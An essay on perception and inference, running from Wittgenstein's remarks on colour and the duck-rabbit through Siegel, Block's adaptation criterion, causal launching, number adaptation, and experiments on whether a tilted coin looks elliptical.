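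The editors' choices have affected how people read the notes. Wittgenstein wrote about certainty and the relation between mental life and behaviour in the same manuscripts as colour, and the editors split the material by subject into separate books. Gierlinger, in *Wittgensteins „Bemerkungen über die Farben“*, objects that they treated some of the dividing lines in the notebooks as breaks between subjects and passed over others without comment. Lugg's dating is partly conjecture, as he says himself, but it is more plausible than assuming that the published order is the order of Wittgenstein's thoughts.

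The puzzle about transparent white probably came from the painter Philipp Otto Runge. Goethe had printed a letter in which Runge says that pure white water is as hard to imagine as clear milk. Wittgenstein asks in I.19 how something transparent can be green but not white. In I.20 he states a rule for how things look through coloured glass, which gives an odd result for white glass:

- Through green glass, something white looks green and something black looks black.
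- By the same rule, through "transparent white" glass something white would look white and something black would look black.
- Colourless glass already does this.

A black drawing on white paper would therefore look the same through white glass as through clear glass, and there would be no reason to call the glass white. Remark I.30 adds a second difficulty. Coloured glass darkens whatever is behind it, and thicker glass darkens it more, so a thick pane of white glass ought to be dark. In I.25 Wittgenstein considers someone watching a black-and-white film, who can see the events as if they lay behind a pane of glass that removed every colour except white, grey and black. Nobody is tempted to call this pane white and transparent, though one might expect to.

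In 1987 Jonathan Westphal used optics to explain why nothing can be both white and transparent. As Lugg summarises it, a transparent surface lets through nearly all the light that falls on it, while a white one reflects or scatters most of it, and no surface can do both. Westphal also held that this shows what white really is, so he took the impossibility to be more than physical. Lugg thinks Westphal has the order of explanation backwards. He reads Wittgenstein as holding that transparent white is logically impossible, so physics could only confirm that nobody will make any.

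In I.31, Wittgenstein asks why we can't even imagine transparent white glass, whether or not any exists. He has good reason to look beyond optics for an answer. People can easily imagine things that physics rules out, such as a stone that falls upwards, and they found clear milk unimaginable long before they knew the law about how light scatters.

But fog is a problem for the view that logic alone rules out transparent white. Fog is whitish, and one can see a black tree through it, though the tree looks grey. This breaks the rule in I.20, under which black stays black. Wittgenstein could answer that fog is cloudy rather than transparent, and in Part II he connects white with cloudiness. But then the impossibility depends on how strictly people use the word "transparent", and scattering explains well why fog turns the tree grey. So Westphal's physics seems to explain why whitish things are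 cloudy, and Wittgenstein's rule why nobody knows what a clear white pane would be. Wittgenstein was not satisfied either. Lugg counts several explanations in the notes, and reports that in III.208 Wittgenstein still felt that white glass must colour black. Gierlinger planned a dissertation on this one problem, tried two approaches that both failed, and wrote about all the remarks instead.

### Patches of paint

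Wittgenstein says in I.19 that a transparent thing looks as if there is something behind it, and that a view of one uniform colour cannot look transparent. No single dab of paint in a picture of a green bottle looks like glass. In I.60 he imagines someone cutting a painting into small, nearly single-coloured pieces and using them as a jigsaw puzzle. Each piece is a flat patch on its own and becomes blue sky, a shadow, a highlight or something transparent only when it is among the others. He asks whether the separate pieces show the true colours of the places in the picture.

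Lichtenberg's argument needs sensations to match the light, so he would have to say that one really senses a set of patches, to which the mind adds linen and dusk. In I.61 Wittgenstein calls it a temptation to think that analysing colour concepts leads in the end to the colours of places in the visual field, free of any illumination, shadow or gloss. In I.59 he paints the view from his window and uses ochre for a certain place on a house. He says that he sees this place in the colour he has painted it, but not that he sees the colour ochre there, because the same paint may look lighter or redder among its neighbours. If someone asked for the exact shade he saw, he could make a paper sample, but he would first have to decide what it meant for the sample to match.

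Lagerspetz develops this into a distinction between two ways of talking about colour. One suits samples, such as the chips on a paint chart. Researchers view these flat and matt, in standard light and against standard grey, so that the question of whether a chip's apparent colour is its real one doesn't arise. The other suits things in a room, where light and shadow vary. Both apply to a realistic picture, since each part of the canvas is a sample and also shows part of a scene. He argues that philosophers go wrong when they treat seeing a room as seeing such a canvas and conclude that the sample colours must be what we "really" see.

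Scholars disagree about how much of an argument Wittgenstein offers here. Marie McGinn wrote in 1991 that the book is exceptionally fragmentary and leaves many of its questions unanswered. Westphal came to read it as a sustained argument against the idea that colours are features of places in the visual field. McGinn's description suits the remarks on transparent white, where Wittgenstein keeps trying new explanations, and Westphal's suits I.59 to I.62. Even there, Wittgenstein shows only that the patches are hard to specify, not that no patches are sensed. A defender of Lichtenberg could say that a person may sense a shade without being able to match it.

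### The boy's hair

The photograph in I.63 is the clearest test of whether people see patches and infer the rest. Wittgenstein describes a black-and-white picture of a man with dark hair and a boy with slicked-back blond hair. They stand in front of a kind of lathe with black-painted castings and smooth axles and gears, which has a grating of light galvanised wire next to it. He says he sees the machined iron as iron-coloured, the boy's hair as blond and the grating as zinc-coloured, although the paper shows only lighter and darker tones of the same kind.

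In I.64 Wittgenstein asks whether he really sees the hair as blond. What could a viewer do to show that he sees it as blond, and doesn't just conclude this from the tones of the photograph? Wittgenstein answers only that those words would be his most direct description of the photograph if someone asked him for one. If the other person didn't accept it, he would have to start looking for another. He adds in I.65 that even the word "blond" can sound blond, so photographed hair can look blond even more easily.

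*Copying Wittengenstein's Remarks in Remarks on Colour*, by Impossible Objects Marfa, reproduces sixty remarks, including an earlier version of this one, III.271. In that version Wittgenstein also asks whether he sees the hair as grey, and whether he only infers that anything that looks like this in the picture must really be blond. He answers that he sees it as blond in one sense and as lighter or darker grey in another. In Part I he replaced that answer with the question about the viewer's reaction.

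There are reasons to think that viewers see the colour of the hair in the photograph rather than infer it. Most viewers don't notice a grey and then consider what colour of hair would produce it. They would also find it hard to describe the picture in greys, as anyone can check by trying to name the tone of the hair without mentioning hair. The hair and the wire look different in a way that "light grey" doesn't capture, even if their tones match. Lugg connects this with III.117, where Wittgenstein says that "blond" differs from "white" much as "zinc-coloured" differs from "grey".

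On the other side, there is no yellow in the photograph. A small square of the hair, cut out and laid on a table, would look grey, and nobody would call it blond. Pale ginger hair might also come out in much the same tone. A viewer who learned that the boy was ginger would stop saying "blond", like the driver with the jammed gauge. What the viewer knows about people probably contributes too. If the same tone surrounded the face of a man of eighty, most people would call his hair grey or white.

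None of this decides the case, because if people describe the old man's hair differently, it may look different to them or they may only judge it differently. Wittgenstein's own evidence has the same weakness. If "blond" is the viewer's most direct description, the viewer takes no noticeable step of inference to reach it. But skilled people often give a conclusion as their most direct description, as when a doctor looks at an X-ray and says that the wrist is broken.

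Arend and Reeves got different settings from the same observers by asking them to match either the hue of a patch or the paper it was made of. If viewers of the photograph were given a similar task, those asked to match its tone would presumably choose a grey chip, and those asked to match the boy's hair would choose a yellowish one. Both choices would be correct. This would support III.271, which allows two senses of "see", better than the claim that people see only grey or the claim that they see only blond. It wouldn't show how viewers arrive at the yellowish chip, since some might simply look and choose while others think about what blond hair is usually like. Wittgenstein raises a similar question about whether a change of aspect, in drawings that can be seen in two ways, is a change in the seeing or in the interpretation.

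### What the use of words leaves open

Lichtenberg claimed that linen at dusk certainly isn't white and that people who call it white have mistaken an inference for a sensation. Wittgenstein answers only the first claim, but he does so convincingly, because the linen fully meets the standard that people apply when they use the word "white". The second claim is about how people come to call the linen white, a question Wittgenstein puts aside in I.39. There he asks what "impression of white" means and says he is not explaining, as the Gestalt psychologists do, how that impression comes about. In I.51 he likewise distinguishes saying what conditions cause an impression of white from saying that it is an impression within a certain arrangement of colours and shapes.

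Describing how people use "white" and "grey" does not explain what leads them to call the linen white and the card grey, so it does not refute Helmholtz's theory. It does remove one bad argument for unconscious inference, which is that people must be inferring because they say more than they can sense.

Some readers think Wittgenstein ignored the science of colour. He invites the complaint in I.22, where he says he wants to find the logic of colour concepts, not a physiological or psychological theory of colour, and that this logic achieves what people have often wrongly expected from a theory. Lugg replies that Wittgenstein accepted the scientific facts and thought they answered different questions. Kusch (2014), in *Wittgenstein as a Commentator on the Psychology and Anthropology of Colour*, goes further, arguing that many of his remarks on colour respond to a particular body of research.

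In 1898 and 1899 the Cambridge researcher W. H. R. Rivers tested the colour vision of islanders in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. He gave them skeins of coloured wool to sort and measured how strong a tint had to be before they could name it. They had one settled word for red and many uncertain ones for blue, and they often sorted blues with greens or violets. Rivers concluded that they were somewhat insensitive to blue. The psychologist Edward Titchener objected in 1916 that Rivers had compared people in dark huts with people in a well-lit laboratory.

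Kusch points out that Wittgenstein worked on the psychology of rhythm in Cambridge between 1911 and 1913 and knew Charles Myers, who had been on the same expedition as Rivers. Wittgenstein later imagined a people with one word for both red and green, such as "leaf-colour", and two further words to tell them apart. They can see the difference, and they turn out to be normal if we teach them our language, but the difference matters less to them than to us. Kusch admits that Wittgenstein never mentions Rivers's work, so the connection is circumstantial, and Wittgenstein could have invented the example independently. But it is hard to maintain that he knew nothing about experiments on perception.

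Wittgenstein's reply to Rivers, if it is one, also counts against his treatment of the photograph. The example of people who say "leaf-colour" shows that we cannot tell what someone sees from the words they find most natural, and must test what they can tell apart. By the same reasoning, if a viewer's first word for the hair is "blond", that does not show that it looks blond to them.

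## The duck-rabbit, seen differently or interpreted differently

Wittgenstein had treated this difficulty more carefully a few years before he wrote about the photograph. In the second part of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), written from 1946 to 1949, he asks what it takes to see a sphere in a picture as floating in the air, and not merely to know that it is supposed to float. He says it isn't enough that "floating" is the first description to hand, because it might simply be the conventional one.

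Wittgenstein's best-known example is a drawing he took from the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow. It shows a head with a dot for an eye and two long projections on one side, which can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Someone who has been seeing a duck may suddenly see a rabbit facing the other way, although the drawing has not changed. Wittgenstein calls this noticing an aspect. He asks whether he really sees something different each time, or only interprets what he sees differently. He is inclined to say that he sees something different, and then asks why.

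Not everyone who looks at the drawing has this experience. A person who has only ever taken it for a rabbit will say "a rabbit" when asked what it is, not "now I am seeing it as a rabbit". Wittgenstein compares this with cutlery, since nobody at dinner sees a fork *as* a fork. People who know about the duck can say that this person sees the drawing as a rabbit, but he is just reporting what he sees, with no idea that there was anything to interpret.

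### Interpreting and seeing

Wittgenstein distinguishes seeing from interpreting mainly because interpreting is a kind of thinking, which is something a person does, whereas seeing is a state. Someone who interprets forms a hypothesis, which may turn out to be false. Suppose the drawing appears in a book without a caption, and a reader decides that it must be a duck because every other picture on the page shows a bird. If he then finds a note by the artist that says "rabbit", he will give up his hypothesis. But he may still see a duck, and the note doesn't show that he was wrong to say he saw one. Wittgenstein says that "I am seeing this figure as a duck" can be verified only in the sense in which "I am seeing bright red" can.

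The contrast between doing something and being in a state is of limited use, because a belief is also a state. A reader who decided last year that the drawing was a duck can still believe it today without doing anything. The point about hypotheses is better, because the artist's intention determines whether the reader's belief is correct but not whether his seeing is. But it applies only to interpretations that a person makes and could state. Helmholtz's unconscious inferences are not something the perceiver does, so the visual system might be interpreting the lines, in Helmholtz's sense, while the viewer simply sees a duck.

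It is also hard to say what has changed when the duck becomes a rabbit. If the viewer copies exactly what she sees before and after the change, the two copies will be the same. Wittgenstein rejects the suggestion that her visual impression has kept its shapes and colours but acquired a new organisation. He objects that this treats the impression as a picture inside her, with organisation as a further ingredient that no real picture could have. To convey what she now sees, she has to do something other than copy, such as point to several pictures of rabbits. He concludes that what she perceives when the aspect changes is a relation between the drawing and other things, rather than a property of the drawing.

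This brings noticing an aspect closer to thought, and Wittgenstein writes that it seems "half visual experience, half thought". He has several grounds for this:

- When a rabbit runs across a field and someone exclaims "A rabbit!", the sight forces the words out of them. Yet a person who exclaims in this way is also thinking about what they see.
- Only people who know what ducks and rabbits look like can see the two aspects of the drawing. Some other figures don't require this. One of them can look like a white cross on black or a black cross on white, and he imagines that a child who can't yet talk might point to each cross in turn.
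- One can ask a person to see the drawing as a duck, and she can try. It makes no sense to order her to see a leaf green.

The appeal to the will is the weakest of these, because people also choose where to look, and they still see what they find there. Having to learn something before one can see it also doesn't show that seeing it involves thought. People have to learn a language before they can hear where one word ends and the next begins, but after that they hear the breaks without thinking.

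Wittgenstein also suggests a test whose result an outsider could check. In a silhouette of an animal with an arrow through its neck, the arrow appears as two separate bits, one at the throat and one at the back. To find out whether a viewer sees an arrow or only knows that the two bits belong to one, he suggests showing the picture for a moment and asking the viewer to draw it. The drawing may be poor, but it will show an animal with an arrow through it, and the viewer will not make certain mistakes. Someone who merely knows what the picture represents would read it like a blueprint. The test seems good at distinguishing an immediate grasp of the picture from a laboured one. It is less good at distinguishing seeing from concluding, since someone who concluded very quickly that there was an arrow would draw one too.

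### Pine trees before and after training

If people can see a drawing as a duck, they may also see many other things that we would expect them to infer. Philosophers call colour, shape, texture and movement low-level properties, and properties such as being a face or being a pine tree high-level. They disagree about whether anyone sees high-level properties. Siegel (2006), in *Which Properties are Represented in Perception?*, argues that perception itself presents some of them, rather than only leading people to believe that things have them.

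Her example is a person who has never learned to recognise pines and takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed wood. Somebody points out which trees they are. After some weeks the pines stand out at a glance, and the wood no longer looks the way it did on the first day. The argument can be set out in four premises:

- Looking at a pine after the training is a different experience, taken as a whole, from looking at the same pine before it.
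- If so, there is a difference in the visual experience, and not only in the thoughts or feelings that go with it.
- If the visual experiences differ, they differ in content, that is, in what they present as being so.
- If they differ in content, the difference is that the later one presents the tree as a pine.

It follows that visual experience can present something as a pine. Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, calls this way of arguing the method of phenomenal contrast: one takes two experiences that plainly differ and looks for the best explanation of the difference. She says the method relies only minimally on introspection, and she applies it to properties as complex as being John Malkovich.

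One rival explanation is that the woodcutter's judgement has changed but her vision has not. On the first day she thought "a tree", and now she thinks "a pine". Siegel replies by imagining that the woodcutter learns the whole wood is a hologram. She stops believing that there are pines in front of her, but the wood looks the same as before, just as some illusions persist after we learn that they are illusions. An opponent can reply that she still has a weaker thought, such as "that looks like a pine". But she would then have to think this whenever a pine caught her eye, which is hard to believe of someone chatting to a colleague as she walks.

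Attention is a more serious rival explanation. A trained woodcutter looks at the needles, bark and branching, which a novice passes over. She therefore takes in more of the tree's shape and texture, which could explain why it looks different to her even if she does not see that it is a pine. She may also have learned to pick out an overall pattern that pines share and most other trees lack. People can learn to respond to a loose pattern, as they do with a friend's handwriting, so the variety in pines' shapes does not show that only their kind unites them. The fourth premise is the weakest, because the other three could be true even if training had changed only which shapes and textures she saw.

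The duck-rabbit gives a cleaner contrast, since the same person sees the same lines differently within a few seconds and learns nothing in between. A change of belief is also unlikely to explain the switch, because the viewer knows throughout that the drawing is ambiguous. But a shift in attention could explain it. A viewer who sees the duck may attend more to the bill, and one who sees the rabbit may attend more to the small dent on the opposite side that serves as its mouth.

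### Adaptation as a test

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) leaves open whether a pine looks different after training because people see that it is a pine or because they see its colours and shapes differently. He says that he can recognise a pipe wrench by sight without seeing it as one. He looks for experimental signs that a state is perceptual, and thinks adaptation may be the most useful. His proposal is roughly that if long exposure to a property changes how that property looks in things seen afterwards, then people see the property and do not merely judge that it is there.

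Lichtenberg's red glass is an example of adaptation, and like most cases it pushes perception away from what came before. After someone watches a waterfall, stationary things seem to move upwards. After half a minute of looking at a grid that leans to the right, an upright grid seems to lean slightly to the left. Block attaches great weight to the fact that adaptation is often retinotopic, meaning that it affects only the part of the retina that received the first stimulus, so it moves with the eyes. Judgements don't seem to behave like this. Someone who has become stricter about what counts as leaning will be stricter wherever the grid falls on the retina.

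Arthur Samuel's experiments on speech, which Block describes, show how the test can separate perceiving from knowing. Samuel replaced the *d* in words such as "academic" with noise, and listeners said that they heard the *d* along with the noise. After hearing many such words, they were more likely to hear an ambiguous sound as a *b*. This adaptation was stronger when the words had a real *d*. It disappeared when Samuel left a silent gap instead of the noise, although listeners still knew which word it was. The adaptation therefore came from seeming to hear the *d* rather than from knowing that it belonged there.

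Judgements can also shift away from what came before. In one study, people who had watched two strong job interviews tended to mark down an average one. Block points out that these shifts were largest for average candidates. Some kinds of visual adaptation tend to be strongest when the earlier and later stimuli are very similar, and others when they are very different, so the interview results fit neither pattern.

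Block treats adaptation as one sign of perception, not as proof. Imagining movement can produce an aftereffect like the waterfall's, so adaptation can also occur when a person uses visual materials in thought. People may also perceive some properties without adapting to them. The psychologist Chaz Firestone suggested to Block that being on the left or the right might be one. In *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, Firestone and Phillips still ask whether thought never adapts. Block answers the charge of circularity by arguing that adaptation agrees with several other signs, including the way experience alternates when each eye receives a different picture. This is reasonable, but it means that adaptation alone can't settle a disputed case.

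The signs are meant to indicate the border between perception and thought, which Block defines in other terms. He holds that perception is by nature iconic, meaning roughly that it represents as a picture does rather than as a sentence does. He also holds that perception, unlike typical thought, does not use concepts or have the structure of a proposition. As evidence he cites infants aged six to eleven months, who sort colours into categories in perception although, he argues, they have no concepts of those colours. If he is right, a viewer might visually categorise the drawing as a rabbit without thinking about rabbits. Block lists Wittgenstein among the opponents of this view, which fits the remark about an experience that is half thought.

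Beck (2024), in *Between Perception and Thought*, objects that some thinking has the same format as perception. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* similarly objects that large parts of cognition depend on iconic representations. A person who pictures a sofa to work out whether it will fit through a door seems to be thinking in something like pictures. Beck prefers to define perception by its dependence on a present stimulus. By that standard, seeing the drawing as a duck is closer to perception than to thought, because it stops when the viewer shuts her eyes, though she can still believe that the artist meant a duck.

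Wittgenstein anticipated the appeal to experiments. He imagines a physiologist who discovers that the eyes follow different paths over a figure depending on which aspect a person sees. Someone then says this shows that noticing an aspect is a kind of seeing. Wittgenstein replies that the speaker has introduced a new criterion for seeing, which can hide the old problem but can't solve it. The same could be said of adaptation. If looking at rabbits for several minutes made the drawing look more like a duck, this would be good evidence about the processing behind the change, but it wouldn't show what people meant by "see" before the experiment. Block doesn't need it to, since he is asking whether seeing and thinking work differently, and ordinary usage can't answer that.

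A harder problem for the test is that an aftereffect may come from the low-level properties that accompany the high-level one. Block reports an experiment by Susilo, McKone and Edwards that tries to separate the two. People stared either at a face with the eyes and mouth stretched apart or at a stretched letter T, and then judged another face or T. If they had adapted only to height, the T should have changed the look of a face as much as another face did. It very nearly did when the faces and letters were upside down, where only 8 per cent of the aftereffect was specific to faces, compared with 55 per cent for upright faces. The faces had the same lines either way up, so something about seeing them as faces probably made the difference. To show that the woodcutter sees pines as pines, one would need an aftereffect that pines produce in her only after her training, and that other objects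 of similar shape and texture do not produce.

### One disc launching another

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte argued that people can see causation, although it seems a much less likely thing to see than a face. In his view, when one billiard ball hits another, people see the first make the second move, rather than just inferring this from the two movements. In his displays, one shape moves up to another and stops, and the other immediately moves off. People say that the first launched the second, although they know that nothing on the screen has hit anything.

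Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013) used adaptation to test this. In their displays, one disc moved up to the edge of a second disc or partly covered it before the second moved off. When the discs do not overlap, the first seems to launch the second, but the more they overlap, the more it looks as if one has passed over the other. After watching a long series of clear launches, viewers judged more of these events to be non-causal than they had before. The aftereffect was retinotopic, meaning that it was tied to the adapted part of the retina, so it did not affect events at the same place on the screen if the viewer's eyes had moved and those events fell elsewhere on the retina. Adaptation to other features of the events did not explain the result.

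The effect's dependence on retinal location is the best evidence that the viewers were not just judging differently. Rolfs and colleagues observe that people may take the same thing for steam over a pot and for smoke over a chimney, so judgements can depend on where something is in the world, but they do not depend on where its image falls on the retina. Kominsky and Wenig (2025) count the result among the strongest evidence that people truly perceive launching.

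Later experiments make it less clear that viewers perceive causation in general. Ohl and Rolfs, in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, showed viewers 320 launches before the first test, and varied the overlap in seven steps from none to complete. The aftereffect did not carry over to launches in a new direction. Kominsky and Wenig also describe events in which the first object hits the second and the two move on together. Adaptation to this kind of pushing is separate from adaptation to launching. Our understanding that one thing can cause another applies to all directions, and to pushes as well as blows. So the visual system may respond to several particular patterns of movement that usually have a cause, and the general notion may come from thought. The viewer could still see that the disc was launched to the right, much as Susilo's viewers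 could see a face without seeing the more general category of a living thing.

A clear launch elsewhere on the screen can make a pair of overlapping discs look like a launch too. *Putting causality into context* reports that launches seen because of such a neighbour are not affected by adaptation. Either a later stage of vision combines the two events, or people are partly judging one event by the other. The lack of adaptation doesn't show which explanation is right if some things that people perceive don't adapt.

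### Whether people see number

The case for seeing number began with a demonstration that David Burr and John Ross published in 2008. A viewer stares for half a minute at a point between two clouds of dots, a dense one on the left and a sparse one on the right. Two new clouds then replace them, each with thirty dots. For a moment there seem to be more dots on the right. Block says that when he shows this to a class, he has to assure people that the video does not start with more dots on that side. The impression is vivid, and people have it even when they know the numbers are equal, so it is unlikely to be a deliberate judgement.

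But clouds with different numbers of dots can also differ in density, meaning how closely packed the dots are, and Frank Durgin and others argued that viewers adapt to density. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected more generally to Block that adaptation can't show whether people see number or see something like density and then judge the number from it. Block's best answer is a 2016 experiment in which people tapped a finger and then estimated how many dots or flashes they saw. They gave lower estimates after tapping fast and higher ones after tapping slowly. The effect was about the same size for a cloud of dots as for a series of flashes, and it appeared only on the side where the person had tapped.

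Taps have no density on a screen, so adaptation to visual density can't explain the effect. Block takes the effect to show that touch and vision share a perceptual representation of number. But if tapping can produce it, part of what adapts may be a sense of quantity that isn't specific to any one of the senses, so the effect may not settle whether we *see* number.

In 2024 Sami Yousif, Sam Clarke and Elizabeth Brannon argued that people do not adapt to number. On their "old news" hypothesis, the visual system filters out items that stay the same. When a hundred dots have been on the left for half a minute, some of the thirty new dots shown there will appear where old ones were and be filtered out, so the left-hand cloud will seem to contain fewer dots. This can be tested by showing people only a few dots first. If people adapt to number, the next cloud should seem to contain more dots than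 it does, whereas filtering could only make it seem to contain fewer. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon reported that their experiments favoured filtering.

Burr, Giovanni Anobile and Roberto Arrighi rejected the criticism and maintained that the evidence for number adaptation was overwhelming. Durgin doubted the old-news hypothesis and still preferred density as the explanation, but he agreed that some of the objections were serious. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon replied that they remained unconvinced. The tapping experiment is hard for them to explain if it holds up, because a tap leaves no dot on the screen to filter out and slow tapping raised the estimates. They can explain the demonstration with the two clouds much more easily.

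If they are right about the dots, the aftereffect is real and visual, but nobody has adapted to number. The rule that we perceive whatever adapts would then not help until we knew what was adapting, which an aftereffect alone doesn't show. The launches raise a milder form of the problem, since the discs' direction of movement turned out to matter. Adaptation is therefore better evidence that something happens in vision than of which property a person sees. A viewer who says there seem to be more dots on the right describes the effect correctly on all these accounts, but she can't tell by looking whether number, density or a few discarded dots produced it.

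## The tilted coin, and whether painters see it differently

It was unclear from the clouds of dots whether people see number or density, and a tilted coin raises a similar question about shape. Most people say that a coin lying on a table looks round. But to draw it accurately from a chair beside the table, they must draw an ellipse, because from there the coin's outline is wider than it is high. If a coin some distance away is turned through an angle θ from facing the viewer, the short axis of its outline is cos θ times the long axis, so at 60 degrees it is half as long. Yet a coin doesn't seem to get narrower when someone turns it in their fingers. This is called shape constancy, and philosophers disagree about whether the viewer sees the ellipse at all.

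John Locke would have said that people see an ellipse and infer that the tilted coin is round. He held that the eye supplies only a flat, shaded shape, and that judgement, out of habit, replaces it with the solid thing that usually causes it. Lichtenberg thought much the same about white linen. But if people saw only the ellipse, beginners should find the coin easy to draw, yet they tend to draw it too round. Locke could reply that habit stops them from noticing the ellipse they see, but he would then need other evidence that they see it.

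A. D. Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel hold that people see only the round coin. Schwitzgebel reports that it looks to him "not elliptical at all, in any sense". If they are right, there must be another explanation of how people can draw the ellipse. Robert Briscoe suggests that people imagine a flat sheet in front of the coin, with a shape on it that would exactly cover the coin, and notice that this shape is an ellipse. They would then be working out the ellipse with the help of imagination.

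Christopher Peacocke, Alva Noë and others think that people see both the round shape and the ellipse. The two don't conflict, because the ellipse can be a fact about the coin as seen from one place. A coin can be round and have an elliptical outline from this chair, just as a tree can be ten metres tall and hide a church from one spot on the road. Cheng, Lin and Wu (2022), in *Perspectival shapes are viewpoint-dependent relational properties*, treat the ellipse this way.

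Philosophers on both sides have mostly relied on what they notice when they look at coins, and they notice different things. In Morales and Cohen's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher and psychologist Jorge Morales argues that introspection is often too unreliable to settle questions like this. So he and two colleagues designed a test that did not require anyone to say how a coin looked.

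### Searching for an ellipse

It takes longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones, because the red triangles look more like the target. Morales, Bax and Firestone reasoned in 2020 that if a tilted round coin looks elliptical in some way, the tilted coin should make a truly elliptical one harder to find. They showed people two coins, one elliptical and one round, and asked them to pick out the elliptical one as fast as they could. The elliptical coin always faced the viewer. The round coin either faced the viewer or was tilted so that its outline had the same proportions as the ellipse.

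People took longer when the round coin stood at an angle. They needed about 540 milliseconds on average in those trials of the first experiment. Assaf Weksler, commenting on the symposium, gave the delay as 50 milliseconds, though in a later chapter he and Benjamin Henke put it at around 70. Morales, Bax and Firestone found a delay in all nine of their experiments, which included versions with:

- coins whose height and width varied separately from their shape, so that people could not simply choose the narrower one;
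- moving coins, which gave more information about depth;
- squares and trapezoids instead of circles and ellipses;
- a pause of one second before people could respond;
- real wooden coins instead of pictures on a screen.

The delay was much smaller after the pause; Weksler puts it at 16 milliseconds. Paul Linton objected that people might simply have had trouble working out the true shape of the tilted coin. In a tenth experiment, the researchers placed real coins at the distance that earlier work had found best for judging shape with two eyes, and the delay remained.

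Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, conclude that the tilted coin and the ellipse share some aspect of their appearance that the ellipse does not share with a round coin facing the viewer. They leave open what this aspect is. They also quote Smith's prediction that in a test he would naturally class a tilted penny with round things seen face on. Participants classed it that way in well over nine trials out of ten, so Smith was right about their choices, but he gave no reason to expect that choosing would take them longer.

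### The criticism by Burge and Burge

In *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022), the vision scientist Johannes Burge and the philosopher Tyler Burge reply that the experiments support no conclusion about how coins look. They point out that people also made more mistakes with the tilted coin. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 94.6 per cent in the first experiment, and from 98.4 to 97.2 per cent in one with real coins. The original paper had reported only the overall figures and said that people were not confused about the true shapes. In what seems a good answer, Morales and Firestone say that they would expect more mistakes if the two coins look alike. The result would have been hard to interpret only if people had been slower but more accurate, since they might then just have been taking more care.

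Burge and Burge also object that the researchers did not isolate shape, because turning a coin changes its shading and shine and exposes its rim. Morales and Firestone reply that these changes should have helped people tell the coins apart, but people did worse.

A stronger objection is that tilting the coin removes evidence of its shape. When both coins face the viewer, they cast different shapes on the retina, which is enough to tell them apart. When the round coin is tilted, the two retinal shapes match, and the viewer has to rely on shading, the rim and other cues that Burge and Burge consider weaker. People respond more slowly when their evidence is poor, so the delay might show only that the tilted coin's true shape was harder to work out, and nothing about how the coin looked once the viewer had worked it out.

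Morales and Firestone accept that this would undermine their interpretation if it were correct. They point out that the experiment with the pause gave people plenty of time to work out both shapes, and that the real coins stood in view for nearly half an hour and everybody could identify them perfectly when there was no hurry. These results make the objection less likely, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. Burge and Burge go too far when they demand that the coins match in every cue except shape. As they say themselves, nobody could then tell the coins apart, so no such experiment is possible. Researchers usually have to combine several imperfect experiments that each rule out something different.

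The two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Burge and Burge accept that a tilted plate appears circular in one sense and elliptical in another. But they say that people only sense the ellipse, meaning that they register it in the retinal image. They reserve "perceiving" for estimating what things in the world are like, which involves constancy. They think the ellipse is probably part of *how* people perceive the plate, not *what* they perceive. Morales and Firestone reply that this is all they need, since Smith and Schwitzgebel deny that the plate looks elliptical in any sense. Burge and Burge still deny that the experiments support the point both sides accept.

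### What the delay can show about experience

Cohen, the other contributor to the symposium, thinks the experiments give good reason to believe that the mind represents the ellipse somewhere. But a response time includes every step from the eye to the key press, so it does not show whether the delay arises in vision or later. It also does not show whether the person is conscious of the ellipse.

Henke and Weksler (2023), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, describe how the delay could arise without the coin looking elliptical to anyone:

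- A person who is looking for an ellipse sets their visual system to favour elliptical shapes.
- Before the person attends to any one object, a fast process picks out likely candidates. If it uses outlines as they fall on the eye, it picks out both the ellipse and the tilted coin, but not a round coin facing the viewer.
- The person then examines the candidates one at a time, which takes longer when there are two.

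Henke and Weksler cite a 2005 experiment by Ulrich Ansorge and Odmar Neumann as evidence that the second step can be unconscious. In the experiment, a cue flashed up and the next display covered it so quickly that people did not consciously see it. The cue still sped up the search when it appeared where the target was about to appear and slowed it when it appeared elsewhere, a difference of about 70 milliseconds. It had no such effect when it was irrelevant to what people were looking for. So an unconscious process can produce a delay as large as the one with the coins.

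Search times can also differ even when similarity is the same. Delwin Lindsey and colleagues asked people to find a pale patch among white patches and patches of a stronger version of its colour. People found pale red much faster than any other pale colour, although they had rated all the pale colours as equally similar to their stronger versions. The case for a shared appearance largely depends on the analogy with red squares and triangles, and this result weakens that analogy.

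The experiment with the pause is harder for Henke and Weksler to explain, because people should have found the ellipse well before the second was up. They suggest that people looked again, or that the early process carries on as long as the coins are in view. Both are possible, but an unconscious process that can operate at any time would be hard to rule out. As a test, they propose showing tilted coins too briefly for anyone to see them consciously. If these coins did not slow the search but other shapes shown as briefly did, the delay would more probably depend on how the coin looked.

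For now, the experiments count against the view that the ellipse disappears from the mind once the visual system has worked out that the coin is round. Henke and Weksler doubt that anyone holds this view. The experiments do not show whether Schwitzgebel is wrong about how the coin looks to him. Mohan Matthen raised another possibility in the symposium discussion, which is that people see both the coin's shape and the angle they see it from. A round coin seen at an angle might then look more like an ellipse seen from the front than a round coin seen from the front does, without anyone seeing a separate ellipse.

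### Thouless's ratio

The British psychologist Robert Thouless took a more direct approach in 1931. He had people look at a tilted disc and reproduce or match the shape they saw. They typically gave an ellipse that was rounder than the disc's projected outline but not a full circle. Thouless called this "phenomenal regression to the real object". He measured it with a ratio:

(log match − log projected) / (log real − log projected)

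Each term is the logarithm of the shape's width divided by its height. A score of 0 means that the person matched the projected outline, and a score of 1 means that they matched the real shape. Suppose a disc is turned through 60 degrees, so that the real proportion is 1 and the projected one is 0.5, and a person chooses an ellipse with a proportion of 0.7. The calculation is:

(log 0.7 − log 0.5) / (log 1 − log 0.5) = 0.146 / 0.301 ≈ 0.49

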